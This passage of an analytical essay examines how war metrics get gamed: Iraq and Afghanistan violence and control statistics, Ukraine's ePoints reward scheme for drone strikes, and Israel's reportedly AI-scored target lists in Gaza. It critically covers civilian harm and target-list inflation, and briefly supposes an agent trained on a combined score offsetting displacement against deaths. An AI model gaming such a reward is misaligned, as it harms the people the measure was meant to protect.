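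This looks like plain measurement error. Nothing suggests that Afghan soldiers hid attacks to please Washington, or that the coalition's staff left them out on purpose. But the error was systematic, because as the coalition handed the war over to Afghan forces, more of the fighting took place without coalition troops there to report it. The handover could therefore make violence appear to fall, and officials were citing falling violence as evidence that Afghan forces were ready to take over. Correcting the 2012 figures did not solve this problem. According to RFE/RL, the coalition conceded afterwards that its database was becoming "more and more inaccurate" as Afghans operated alone.

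The coalition also said that the correction did not change its view of the war. That is defensible if its view rested on other evidence, and officials did cite some, such as the concentration of violence in areas where few Afghans lived. But in that case the 7 percent figure, though useful in speeches, had mattered little to the assessment.

### Which killings were sectarian?

In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced the surge, an increase of about 30,000 U.S. troops in Iraq. It was meant to secure Baghdad, where Sunni and Shiite groups were killing each other's civilians. The number of sectarian killings became a central measure of whether the surge was working.

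*What Defines a Killing as Sectarian?* (DeYoung, 2007) describes how a six-person military team in Baghdad counted sectarian killings. The team collected reports of civilian deaths from coalition troops, Iraqi police and people who telephoned about a body. It removed duplicates and judged each case against a written definition, which required that the "primary motivation" be ethnicity or sect. The team treated torture, a single shot to the head or a body left at a known dumping ground as signs of a sectarian killing. On this basis, it classified a man found with one bullet in his head as a victim of sectarian violence, but not four men found shot many times two days earlier. It sometimes inferred a victim's sect from the neighborhood where the body was found.

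The definition of sectarian deaths left out many killings. When a car bomb near Ramadi killed two Iraqi policemen, the military counted them separately. As emptywheel's *No Shiite Sherlock* (2007) pointed out, the definition also excluded Shiites killed by other Shiites, although such violence was increasing in the south. The criteria also depended heavily on how people were killed, so if a militia had switched from executions to spraying people with gunfire, the team might have recorded fewer sectarian deaths while just as many people died.

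In September 2007, General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, told Congress that sectarian deaths had fallen by more than 55 percent since December. The figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. defends sectarian death figures* and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Security Statistics*.

| Monthly count | December 2006 | August 2007 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectarian deaths, US military | about 2,200 | under 1,000 | over 55% |
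| All violent civilian deaths, US military | about 3,000 | about 1,500 | 45–50% |
| War-related civilian deaths, Iraqi ministries | 2,075 | 1,773 | 15% |

The military's count of sectarian deaths in December was higher than the Iraqi ministries' count of all civilian war deaths that month. The two sources were clearly counting different sets of deaths, so their percentages cannot show which trend was right. Other counts for August ranged from 1,809, from the Associated Press, to 2,890, which an unnamed Iraqi official gave to McClatchy Newspapers.

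Some of the accusations against Petraeus went too far. An intelligence official had told the *Washington Post* that a killing was classed as sectarian if the bullet went through the back of the head and criminal if it went through the front. Petraeus denied this and cited the military's three-page method, which covered civilians shot anywhere in the head. Congress's auditors raised a more serious objection. GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007) concluded that it could not determine whether sectarian violence had fallen, because measuring it requires knowing the killer's intent. The auditors instead looked at attacks on civilians, which can be counted without guessing a motive, and found that the daily average had stayed about the same for six months.

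The Pentagon also raised its baseline, the count of sectarian killings in 2006, between its March and June 2007 reports and again in September. According to DeYoung, the first increase occurred because analysts had missed a backlog of Iraqi government data, and the second because the Pentagon began to include deaths from vehicle and suicide bombings. The blog Informed Comment (2007) argued that a pattern of undercounting practically guarantees that recent months will look like progress. If 1,000 people die every month but a fifth of the records arrive half a year late, the latest month will show 800 deaths and months with complete records will show 1,000, an apparent fall of 20 percent. Late records can explain the first increase but not the second, because the Pentagon had deliberately excluded the bombing deaths.

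The best defense of Petraeus's figures came from Stephen Biddle, who had advised him that spring, and Jeffrey Friedman, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iraq Data Debate*. They compared the military's count of all civilian deaths with those of news agencies and independent groups. The sources disagreed widely about individual months, with counts for September 2006 ranging from 842 to 3,389. But every source that covered both years showed deaths rising in 2006 and then declining from that year's peak. The military's figure lay between the highest and lowest of the others in eighteen of twenty months. On average it was about 4 percent above the other sources in 2006 and 4 percent below them in 2007. Both differences made the surge look more successful, but together they could make a flat trend look like a fall of only about 8 percent, far less than the fall Petraeus reported.

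This is good evidence that fewer civilians were dying, but weaker evidence about sectarian deaths, which the outside sources did not count in the same way. It also does not show why deaths fell. Militias had driven many families out of mixed neighborhoods, leaving fewer people there to kill. The Iraqi Red Crescent counted about 499,000 internally displaced people in February 2007 and 1,128,000 in July. Sectarian deaths could therefore have fallen partly because the militias had achieved their purpose. Biddle and Friedman replied that such violence often moves to the next block instead of ending, and that the available data could not separate the effect of displacement from that of the surge or of some militias' decisions to stop fighting. They also thought Petraeus should have discussed displacement.

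Critics accused Petraeus of selecting favorable statistics. Rand Beers, a former White House adviser, objected to his use of December 2006 as the starting point, since a comparison that begins near a peak exaggerates the decline. But December was also the last month before Bush announced the surge, so it was a natural choice. The dispute was mostly about how to classify deaths and which comparisons to present, and it does not show that troops or analysts changed their behavior to lower the count.

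### The size and readiness of local forces

The United States hoped to leave once Iraqis could fight for themselves, so it also tracked Iraqi forces. By 2007 it had provided about $19.2 billion to train and equip some 350,000 soldiers and police. GAO gave several reasons not to treat this headcount, which was an output, as a measure of security. Only about 65 percent of authorized personnel were in the field at any time, because leave was generous and many men were absent without permission. The police lost more than a fifth of their members each year. Militias had influence in every part of the Interior Ministry, so some of the police counted may have been helping the groups the Americans were fighting.

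American advisers who worked inside Iraqi units helped to rate the units' readiness. A unit at level 1, the highest, had to be fully capable of planning, executing and sustaining independent operations. In 2006 the coalition deleted the words "fully" and "independent" from the definition, and Pentagon officials could not give the auditors a reason. An easier standard allows more units to pass without any of them improving, so among the Iraqi measures this change comes closest to proxy gaming. But the motive is unknown, and fewer Iraqi army units were operating independently in July 2007 than in March.

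Some of that decline may have come from a change in the standard. The government had raised the authorized size of units by 20 percent, and the Bush administration said this was one reason fewer units reached level 1. A battalion that was full under the old authorized size would be only 83 percent full under the new one, even if it had lost no soldiers.

### Who controls a district?

In Afghanistan the most widely cited measure was the share of the country that the government held. The coalition's regional commands rated each of 407 districts as under government control or influence, under insurgent control or influence, or contested. Staff then added up the number of districts, the estimated population and the land area under each rating. In May 2017 the coalition told SIGAR that it was improving the method by making it more subjective, so that the ratings would rest on the informed opinions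 of regional commanders. Relying on their opinions had some merit, because a commander may know that the Taliban rule a district at night even though the government's flag flies over its headquarters.

But informed people can draw the line between categories differently. In July 2018 the coalition placed 226 districts under government control or influence and called 132 contested. Long War Journal's *Afghanistan watchdog* put those numbers at 145 and 199. Their counts of Taliban-held districts were close (49 and 52), so most of the disagreement was about how secure a district had to be before it counted as the government's.

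In November 2017 General John Nicholson, the coalition commander in Afghanistan, made it a priority for the Afghan government to control 80 percent of the population by the end of 2019. A year later the figure was about 63 percent, according to *Operation Oversight* (2019), a podcast from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). The government's share of districts fell from 72 percent in November 2015 to 54 percent in October 2018, according to KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have a Key Data Point*. In March 2019 the coalition, by then under a new commander, told SIGAR that it had stopped the assessments because they were "of limited decision-making value."

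The coalition justified dropping the ratings by saying that they were uncertain and that its new aim, a negotiated settlement, might not depend on who held which district. However, in late January it had told SIGAR that the lack of movement in the same data supported its view that the war was in a stalemate, and it considered a shared perception of stalemate necessary for a settlement. SIGAR acknowledged the ratings' flaws but pointed out that they were the coalition's only unclassified measure that consistently tracked changes on the ground. The military offered no replacement, although Heather Robinson, who wrote SIGAR's security reports, said it usually dropped a measure when it had a better one.

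Nicholson's target gave regional commanders, who rated their own areas, a reason to grade generously. There is no direct evidence that they did. The ratings barely moved between May 2017 and October 2018, although generous grading could have concealed a decline. The clearest reaction to the unwelcome number was that headquarters stopped producing it. This didn't require anyone to inflate the ratings, but the public could no longer check progress toward a goal that the previous commander had announced. The remaining measures were getting worse. Average monthly attacks rose by 19 percent from one reporting period to the next, in a season when fighting had usually subsided.

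### Insurgents killed or captured

Body counts also returned. In 2009 the coalition's chief spokesman in Afghanistan ordered the military not to publish them because he considered them of little relevance to Afghans' lives. Petraeus took command there in 2010 and, according to The New Republic's *The Vietnamization of Afghanistan*, was soon reporting that his forces had killed or captured 235 insurgent leaders and 1,066 ordinary fighters in three months. That November the coalition announced that night raids had killed nearly 1,000 insurgents since August.

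Such totals come from the forces that carry out the raids and depend on those forces having identified the right people. Some coalition announcements spoke only of "suspected" insurgents. Afghans with private feuds sometimes gave American troops false information about their rivals, and a man captured on such a tip could be counted just like a Taliban commander. Even when the raids removed real insurgents, the Taliban might easily replace them. Lawrence Kaplan argued in the *New Republic* article that the number meant nothing while the enemy could draw on a vast supply of recruits in Pakistan.

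There was probably pressure to raise the count, but the article does not show that it changed how troops fought. It describes commanders who had already shifted from protecting the population toward killing and capturing insurgents, partly because Washington wanted results before withdrawing. That shift would have led to more raids even if nobody had published a total. Showing that the count itself caused raids would require evidence such as units choosing easy targets over important ones because both counted equally. Without such evidence, the case shows that a risky measure came back into use, but not that anyone gamed it.

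### Common measures and their critics

RAND analyst Ben Connable put much of the blame on the way headquarters combined its data. His 2012 monograph, which Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarizes, argues that campaign assessment relies too much on aggregated numbers. Counterinsurgency is decentralized, with different grievances and armed groups in each district, and Connable argued that centralized assessment is fundamentally at odds with it. Headquarters favors measures that staff can count and add together, but the totals leave out the local facts needed to interpret each count.

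In Iraq's Anbar province, attacks fell from roughly 1,350 a month in October 2006 to a little over 200 in August 2007, after Sunni tribes began to cooperate with the Americans. In Nineveh province, attacks rose and fell. A national total combines the two, so a reader could credit the surge in Baghdad with a decline that tribal leaders had brought about in Anbar. Collecting more data does not solve this problem. In War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?*, a conference organizer recalls that in 2009 someone offered him a drive with 47 terabytes of metrics on Afghanistan. The article criticizes the military for still not understanding what was going on.

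Jonathan Schroden deployed repeatedly to Afghanistan as an assessment analyst. In his review *Assessing War* (2016), he agrees with the book's editors that scholars and military writers have neglected strategic assessment, one of a commander's most vital and difficult tasks. A 2012 paper from the Center for Naval Analyses, where Schroden works, attributes part of the trouble with assessments to faulty assumptions, ambiguous metrics and analysts who do not fully understand what the commander expects from them. Better data would not fix an assessment if the analysts did not know which decision it was meant to inform.

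SIGAR's complaint was almost the opposite of Connable's. By 2019 the military had classified or restricted data on Afghan casualties, detailed unit strengths and performance ratings, and had then abandoned the district assessments. SIGAR wanted a consistent public measure, even a crude one. The two positions can be reconciled, because a colonel deciding how to deal with one valley needs local detail, while a legislature deciding whether to fund another year of war cannot read a separate narrative for each of 407 districts.

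Defenders of common measures also argue that imperfect counts are useful if they are consistent, as the military historian Max Boot did for the figures from Iraq. If the military misses 40 percent of killings every month, its totals will be much too low, but the percentage change will be right. The argument holds only while the missed share stays constant, and in Afghanistan the coalition missed more attacks as it handed over the fighting.

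Comparing several independent measures can expose such a problem. SIGAR compared the coalition's attack records with those of the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project, which collects incidents from media reports. Eight provinces appeared in the top ten of both lists for 2018. Because the two sources gather data so differently, this overlap is decent evidence that both had identified many of the most violent places.

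Comparison is just as useful when the sources disagree. For 2018, the United Nations counted 10,993 civilians killed or injured in Afghanistan and the coalition counted 9,214, a fairly modest difference. But for casualties from air strikes by the coalition and Afghan forces, the UN counted 1,015 and the coalition only 183. The UN visited sites and hospitals and interviewed witnesses, while the coalition relied mainly on reports from its own and Afghan forces. Pilots see little of what happens on the ground, and military organizations have reasons not to look for their own mistakes. The figures don't show how much each of these explains the gap, but they show that the coalition's count differed most from the UN's, in proportion, on the harm its own side had caused.

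The defenders' case is strongest when people read the measures separately and ask why they diverge. In Iraq, an attentive reader could learn more from seeing deaths fall while displacement rose than from either number alone. A reward function that added the two into one score would have discarded that information, and an agent trained on the score could have offset the penalty for driving people out of their homes by reducing deaths.

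## Ukraine's points for confirmed drone strikes

Ukraine combines very different battlefield results into one score that its units can spend. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, which began as a trial in August 2024, a unit that proves it has hit a Russian soldier, vehicle or weapon earns "ePoints", which it exchanges for drones and other equipment. American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan mostly used their metrics to track the war's progress, but Ukrainian officials also want to influence what their troops attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the programme as minister of digital transformation and has since become defence minister, told the BBC in *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that officials can see motivation change when they change the point values.

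### How a strike becomes a drone

Many of the strikes use first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. The video cuts out on or just before impact, so the crew needs a second drone to film the result from a distance. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) describes this requirement, which was still in force in May 2026, when The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* reported that each claim needs at least two supporting videos.

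The unit uploads its videos to DELTA, the military's system for tracking the battlefield. Analysts in Kyiv examine thousands of hits a day, deciding whether the crew destroyed the target or only hit it, and which unit deserves the credit. Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, took over this checking in the summer of 2025, according to *Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System* (Litnarovych and Frolova, 2025). The unit spends its points in an online shop called the Brave1 Market, where it orders from manufacturers and the state pays. In April 2025 a Vampire, a bomber drone that carries 15 kilograms of explosives, cost 43 points, according to *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators* (Khomenko). A destroyed tank earned 40 points.

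Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026) reports that nearly 95 percent of the units that operate drones had joined the points scheme by April 2026. Since January they had used points to order equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias, and had received more than 181,000 items in addition to normal state supplies. In July the head of Brave1 said that purchases with points alone had been about 5 billion hryvnias a month since spring, according to RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* (2026). Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (2026) reports that front-line units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment from a catalogue of 1,800 items by 11 November, though that total may include purchases with money, which the shop also accepts.

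Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that the National Guard has earned more than 1.7 million points, which its commander equates to $195 million. That makes a point worth about $115. At this rate, killing a Russian infantryman earns about $1,400 of equipment and destroying a tank earns about $4,600.

### A reward function that commanders can edit

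Published point values differ, partly because the government keeps changing them and partly because it classifies the current list. The figures below come from officials, soldiers and journalists.

| Result | Early programme | April to July 2025 | After September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2 (3 in Shevko's account) | 6 | 12 |
| Soldier captured | no figure | 10 times a kill | 120 |
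| Drone operator killed | no figure | 3.2, according to one officer | about 25 |
| Tank damaged | no figure | 20 | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | no figure | 40 | 40 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | no figure | up to 50 | no new figure |

It is unclear when the points for a soldier doubled to 12. Shevko wrote in June 2025 that a soldier could already earn a unit up to 12 points, but Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* dates the doubling to September. In mid-2026, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* still gave the value as roughly six, probably from an old list. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* gives 12, a figure he got from the agency's director.

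The list works as a reward function, although the agents are people who also have orders and consciences. A mission's expected score is the points for each possible result, times the chance of that result and the chance of proving it on video, added up over all the results. In an invented example, a crew has enough drones for one mission. It could hunt a tank hidden behind the Russian lines, with a 30 percent chance of destroying it and a 20 percent chance of only damaging it, or attack infantry approaching a Ukrainian trench, where it expects to kill two soldiers. If the crew can film everything, the expected scores are as follows.

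| Mission | Soldier worth 2 | Soldier worth 6 | Soldier worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt the tank | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Attack the infantry | 4 | 12 | 24 |

A crew that cared only about points would hunt the tank under the first two tariffs and attack the infantry under the third. Raising the points for a soldier from 2 to 6 triples the reward for the infantry mission, but this crew would switch only once a soldier is worth more than 8. Other crews face different odds and switch at different values, so an increase may change what some units target and not others. It also makes every other target relatively less attractive, even though their points stay the same.

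The scores do not account for the danger a target poses to Ukrainian troops on the ground. Two Russian soldiers earn a crew the same points whether they are about to overrun a Ukrainian position or are carrying water a few kilometres away. Shevko reports that when equipment earned many more points than infantry, some drone teams chased armoured vehicles and ignored Russian infantry who were getting dangerously close. After heated discussions with drone commanders, the General Staff raised the score for a soldier to 6 points.

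Changing the points to fix one problem can lead to new complaints. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a drone pilot and officer, objected that the higher reward for infantry encouraged crews to kill "cannon fodder" rather than skilled drone operators, and that they no longer had an incentive to find the air defence systems that shoot down Ukraine's most expensive drones. Officials later raised the reward for a drone operator to 25 points, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025).

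### Points for other work

Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. This is one of the better features of the list, since it gives crews a strong reason to accept a surrender. It also shows that points can reward something other than destruction if officials think of it in advance.

Reconnaissance originally earned no points, although strikes depend on it. Units can now earn points by marking a target on a digital map for another unit's drone to hit, which Fedorov calls "Uber targeting". In September 2025 the government added points for supply runs by ground robots, according to dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program*. Units now earn points for evacuations too. In March 2026 the defence ministry extended the system to snipers, army aviation and the mobile crews that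 shoot down Shahed attack drones. The ministry's *Updated e-Points system* also announced a multiplier for innovative uses of unmanned systems.

Fedorov told The Guardian that the military also rewards units for using drones partly controlled by artificial intelligence. The software recommends a target and steers the drone in the last moments of its flight. If the pilot still chooses the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon. This reward is unusual because it is for using a method rather than achieving a result. It may lead crews to try an unfamiliar tool that turns out to be better, or to use the tool where a good pilot would do better without it. The strike rate alone would not be enough to tell which had happened.

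The programme may also influence AI through its video-verified strike records, which the defence ministry says support the training of AI models. Those records contain the strikes that crews chose to make, partly with the points list in mind, and managed to film. A model trained to imitate those strikes could therefore learn some of the list's priorities even if nobody gave it the list.

### Have the points led to more hits?

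In remarks that Low (2025) reproduces, Fedorov said that raising the value of a soldier from two points to six had doubled the number of enemies destroyed in one month. In September 2025, drone units reported more than 18,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded, twice as many as in October 2024. In March 2026, the figure reached a record of over 35,300 killed or seriously wounded, which the ministry attributed partly to the higher reward.

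Much else changed between the months being compared. Russia began to rely on small groups of infantry, on foot or on motorbikes, so officials raised the reward. Drones would probably have hit more soldiers whatever the reward, because more were crossing open ground. The comparison with October 2024 is particularly weak evidence that doubling the reward to 12 points had an effect, because the change came into effect only in September 2025 itself. More units may also have been taking part. The Guardian reports that the number rose from 95 in August to 400, although Litnarovych and Frolova had put it above 400 in July.

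The programme's effect is also hard to measure, because it rewards crews for proving hits as well as for making them. Suppose crews hit 1,000 soldiers a month both before and after an increase in the points per hit, but film 40 percent of the hits beforehand and 80 percent afterwards. Confirmed hits would double from 400 to 800, although actual hits had not increased. A fair test would need a comparison group. The ministry could, for example, raise the points for randomly chosen brigades a month before the others and compare their results, preferably using evidence that did not depend on the crews' own filming.

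There is better evidence that point values affect which targets units choose. In *Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (Business Insider, 2026), Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, said the updated rewards encourage units to pursue harder targets, including trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for his regiment, said the system was "absolutely" changing what soldiers attacked. Soldiers quoted in a New York Times article, which jb42frabel (2025) reposted in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*, said some infantry units had created drone teams to earn points. These are impressions, but they come from people who can see units making different choices. They also make the complaints about gaming more plausible, since crews who respond to well-chosen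 point values will probably respond to badly chosen ones too.

Many soldiers like the programme because it supplies equipment they need. Zhluktenko called it "a lifeline" and said units could buy the particular drones their pilots were used to. A soldier in the 22nd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that it helped motivate exhausted men. Another soldier thought it did nothing about the deeper problem, saying points would not stop people from fleeing the military.

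Even an accurate count of casualties would not show whether the programme is helping Ukraine win. President Volodymyr Zelensky wants to raise Russian losses to about 50,000 a month, more than Russia can replace. This is the same idea as the crossover point in Vietnam. The Ukrainian count is much better than the American body count because outsiders check videos of each claim. But Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told The Washington Post that the reports combine dead and wounded, and some of the wounded may return to fight. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment said Russia's losses were keeping it from building reserves, but killing infantry would not be enough to win.

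### The gaming that soldiers describe

Unfilmed work is the best-documented problem because it follows directly from the rules. Denys N., a pilot in the 152nd Jaeger Brigade, told Shevko that his crew had recently hit 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three vehicles. To claim the points, the crew needed footage from both the attack drone and a second drone. Often one video is missing because the attack drone's signal failed or the second drone was busy directing artillery. A soldier in another regiment said that his unit flew missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines that did not count because nobody could confirm the results. In January 2026 the ministry announced in *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* that it would award more points for strikes at longer range. This can compensate for the difficulty of those strikes, but crews still earn no points for a strike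 without video.

Soldiers also compete for credit. One who gave his name as Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately struck vehicles that others had already disabled. Striking a disabled tank can be useful, because the Russians may recover and repair it. It becomes proxy gaming when the crew does it for the points and neglects something more urgent, but nobody can tell from the video of the strike whether this happened.

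Competition can also discourage cooperation. Shevko reports that some units withhold intelligence from their neighbours, and that others leave positions vulnerable by moving drones from quiet parts of the front to busy ones. dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard* provides much weaker evidence. It collects unverified replies to an August 2025 post on the social network Threads in which Fedorov praised the programme. One user, apparently a soldier, wrote that so many crews rushed to each target that friendly drones had collided and exploded. Others said that units were sharing less information.

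Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames selfish commanders rather than the programme and says they are a minority. He said that after his regiment and another unit destroyed three vehicles together, each commander urged the other to take credit for a disputed one. He also told The Guardian that his crews are sometimes ordered to attack low-scoring targets, and that they do so first. Andriy Poltoratskyi, another drone commander, said that the competition stops when the Russians launch an offensive. This defence is reasonable, since soldiers defending their own country have strong reasons to care about more than points. But Fedorenko's regiment is one of the highest scorers, and a reward that works well only under unselfish commanders is still flawed. None of the soldiers or officials gives figures for how common the problems are.

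Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a charity that supports the army, made a broader criticism in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints, we are creating*. He argued that priorities now came from a table of coefficients instead of from the commander and the situation. He pointed out that units earned no points for preventing the Russians from surrounding Pokrovsk, a town then under attack in eastern Ukraine. He also asked why Ukraine was losing towns if its drone units had become so efficient. Those losses don't show that the programme failed, because Ukraine might have lost more towns without it. His point about the missing objective is stronger. Holding a town depends on many units and on work that no single video can show, so it is hard to award points for it.

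### Who gets the drones

Units use points to get drones, which they need to earn more points. Fedorov described this to The Guardian as a self-reinforcing cycle and presented it as an advantage, because equipment goes to those who use it well. Denys compared it to football's Premier League, where a team without money never catches up. In May 2026, units earned 914,101 points, and the highest-ranked unit, a special operations centre of Ukraine's security service, earned 11 percent of them.

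A total score is a poor measure of how well a unit uses drones, though that concentration could still be deserved. If one unit has 100 drones and hits 50 targets, while another has 10 drones and hits 6 similar ones, the smaller unit hits more targets per drone but earns less than an eighth of the points. A unit may also score low because it is guarding a quiet sector with few targets. Shevko quotes a critic who feared that such sectors would lack weapons when fighting reached them. Ordinary supplies reduce this danger, and in mid-2025 many units got only about a fifth of their drones through the programme.

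Late deliveries were also a problem, though officials seem to have largely fixed it. In June 2025 Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commands a drone company, said her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had earned. By November 2026, items in stock arrived in about eight days.

### Unlawful strikes and false claims

Two US Army lawyers, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), argue that the programme could help Ukraine comply with the law of war because crews have to document their attacks, which lets investigators check afterwards whether the target was lawful. They also warn, without reporting any cases, that units might submit only the footage that makes them look good, or strike on incomplete intelligence to earn points. They think the shortage of munitions would discourage hasty strikes, but that may be optimistic because successful strikes earn units more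 munitions.

Russian propagandists have spread a story that Ukrainian soldiers buy fake strike videos to earn points. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* found no evidence for it, and the narrator's voice in the video that made the allegation was almost certainly AI-generated.

The points system may also encourage crews to kill wounded soldiers, depending on which account of it is correct. NDTV, citing The Times, reported in May 2026 that crews earn 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing one. A crew would then gain four points by returning to kill a soldier it had already wounded, which is illegal if he can no longer fight. The ministry, however, describes a single reward for killing or seriously wounding a soldier, which would remove the incentive. No soldier or journalist cited here describes a crew doing this for points. If it did happen,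 officials would be less likely to hear of it than of unrewarded reconnaissance, because no Ukrainian unit would have lost points and so have a reason to complain.

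## Software-generated target lists and strike totals in Gaza

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly used software called Lavender to score people before strikes, whereas Ukrainian units earn points after them. A high enough Lavender score could reportedly make a man a target. A related system, the Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. Neither is an autonomous weapon, because people approve and carry out the strikes. But the quality of a target list then depends on how carefully people check it, and the Israeli military and some of its officers describe that check very differently.

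Most of the detailed allegations come from two investigations by the online magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *'Lavender'* (2024) on six intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with the AI tools. All of them spoke anonymously. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says it is "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them for unlawful strikes.

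### What the two systems do

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines large datasets and, in the IDF's description, suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate for links to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024), relying on media reports, says its suggestions include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are high-rises and public buildings that the military reportedly bombs so that shocked civilians will put pressure on Hamas.

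According to the officers, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looks for the same characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of such characteristics, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Many civilians also change phones and addresses often during a war.

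Human Rights Watch thinks the method is probably positive-unlabeled learning, in which the training data contain some known militants and many people whose status nobody has confirmed. Because the data contain no confirmed civilians, the error rate is hard to estimate until someone investigates a sample of the names.

The IDF calls Lavender a database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence, and doesn't mention a score. But in a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI center described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Human Rights Watch believes this tool is either Lavender or based on the same technology. There is therefore good evidence that the military had a scoring system, but much weaker evidence about how it used the scores during the war.

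### From a score to a strike

In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long manual investigation of each one. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, it made every member of Hamas's military wing, however junior, a possible target. Analysts could not investigate tens of thousands of people by hand, so they checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, commanders let officers use the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

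Because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, an officer then checked that the target was a man, often by listening to the target's voice. This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. Tracking software called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when the man entered his family's home, and the air force usually struck the house with unguided bombs to save more expensive ones.

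| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | The Israeli military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's output | Up to 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | A database, not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Human check | About 20 seconds per junior target | An analyst examines the intelligence independently, and an authorized officer approves the target |
| Errors | About 10 percent of names | No figure, but the tools make errors less likely |
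| Accepted civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant | A separate assessment for every strike, never one for a whole category |
| Decision to strike | Officers treated Lavender's output much like an order | An operational commander decides |

B., a senior officer, said that the limit on civilian deaths was 15 in the first week and then fell to five. According to B., the lower limit made attacks difficult because whole families were at home, and the military then raised it again. For comparison, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led campaign against the Islamic State, said that his forces' limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

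Much of the IDF's account describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did in particular weeks. Both could be accurate if commanders relaxed the rules or officers ignored them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible and argues that the main issue is what analysts do after the machine's initial analysis.

The officers' testimony does not establish how many people the military attacked mainly because of a score. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly because the military wanted to save bombs. But other sources said that permission to rely on Lavender's lists came only about two weeks into the war.

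### What the 90 percent figure leaves out

In the sample analysts drew, 90 percent of the names were correct at the threshold then in use. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The 90 percent figure would not apply to those days.

To see why, suppose that software scores 30,000 militants and one million other people. All the numbers here are invented.

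| Lowest score on the list | Militants listed | Others listed | Total names | Wrong names | Wrong among the names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10% | |
| 80 | 24,000 | 10,000 | 34,000 | 29% | 57% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 30,000 | 57,000 | 53% | 87% |

At a threshold of 80, the software lists only 1 percent of the people who are not militants. Non-militants outnumber militants by 33 to one, so that 1 percent is 10,000 people. An officer who still believed the 90 percent figure would expect 3,400 wrong names on this list.

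In general, if there are *M* militants and *N* others, and the list at threshold *t* includes a fraction *h*(*t*) of the militants and *f*(*t*) of the others, then

share of wrong names = *N f*(*t*) / [*M h*(*t*) + *N f*(*t*)].

If the software works as intended, people with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so lowering the threshold raises the share of people on the list who are not militants.

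If 10 percent of the 37,000 people were wrong, that would be 3,700 people. The real number may well have been higher, because B. called 37,000 the peak and said that the total depended on where the military set the bar. (These are people marked, not people killed.)

The sample also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is looser than membership of its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defense workers. If the analysts who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such a worker as correctly identified. Even when the target was correctly identified, the military could bomb the wrong man. B. said most mistakes occurred because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, whom the military then bombed at home. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*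 found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

### Gaming a list without a learning machine

People who use software to rank other people as targets may have reasons to want a longer list, even though the software itself does not plan ahead or benefit from strikes. A source who worked in the military's target-production division told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." One source, identified as B., said that superiors shouted at officers to produce more targets. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

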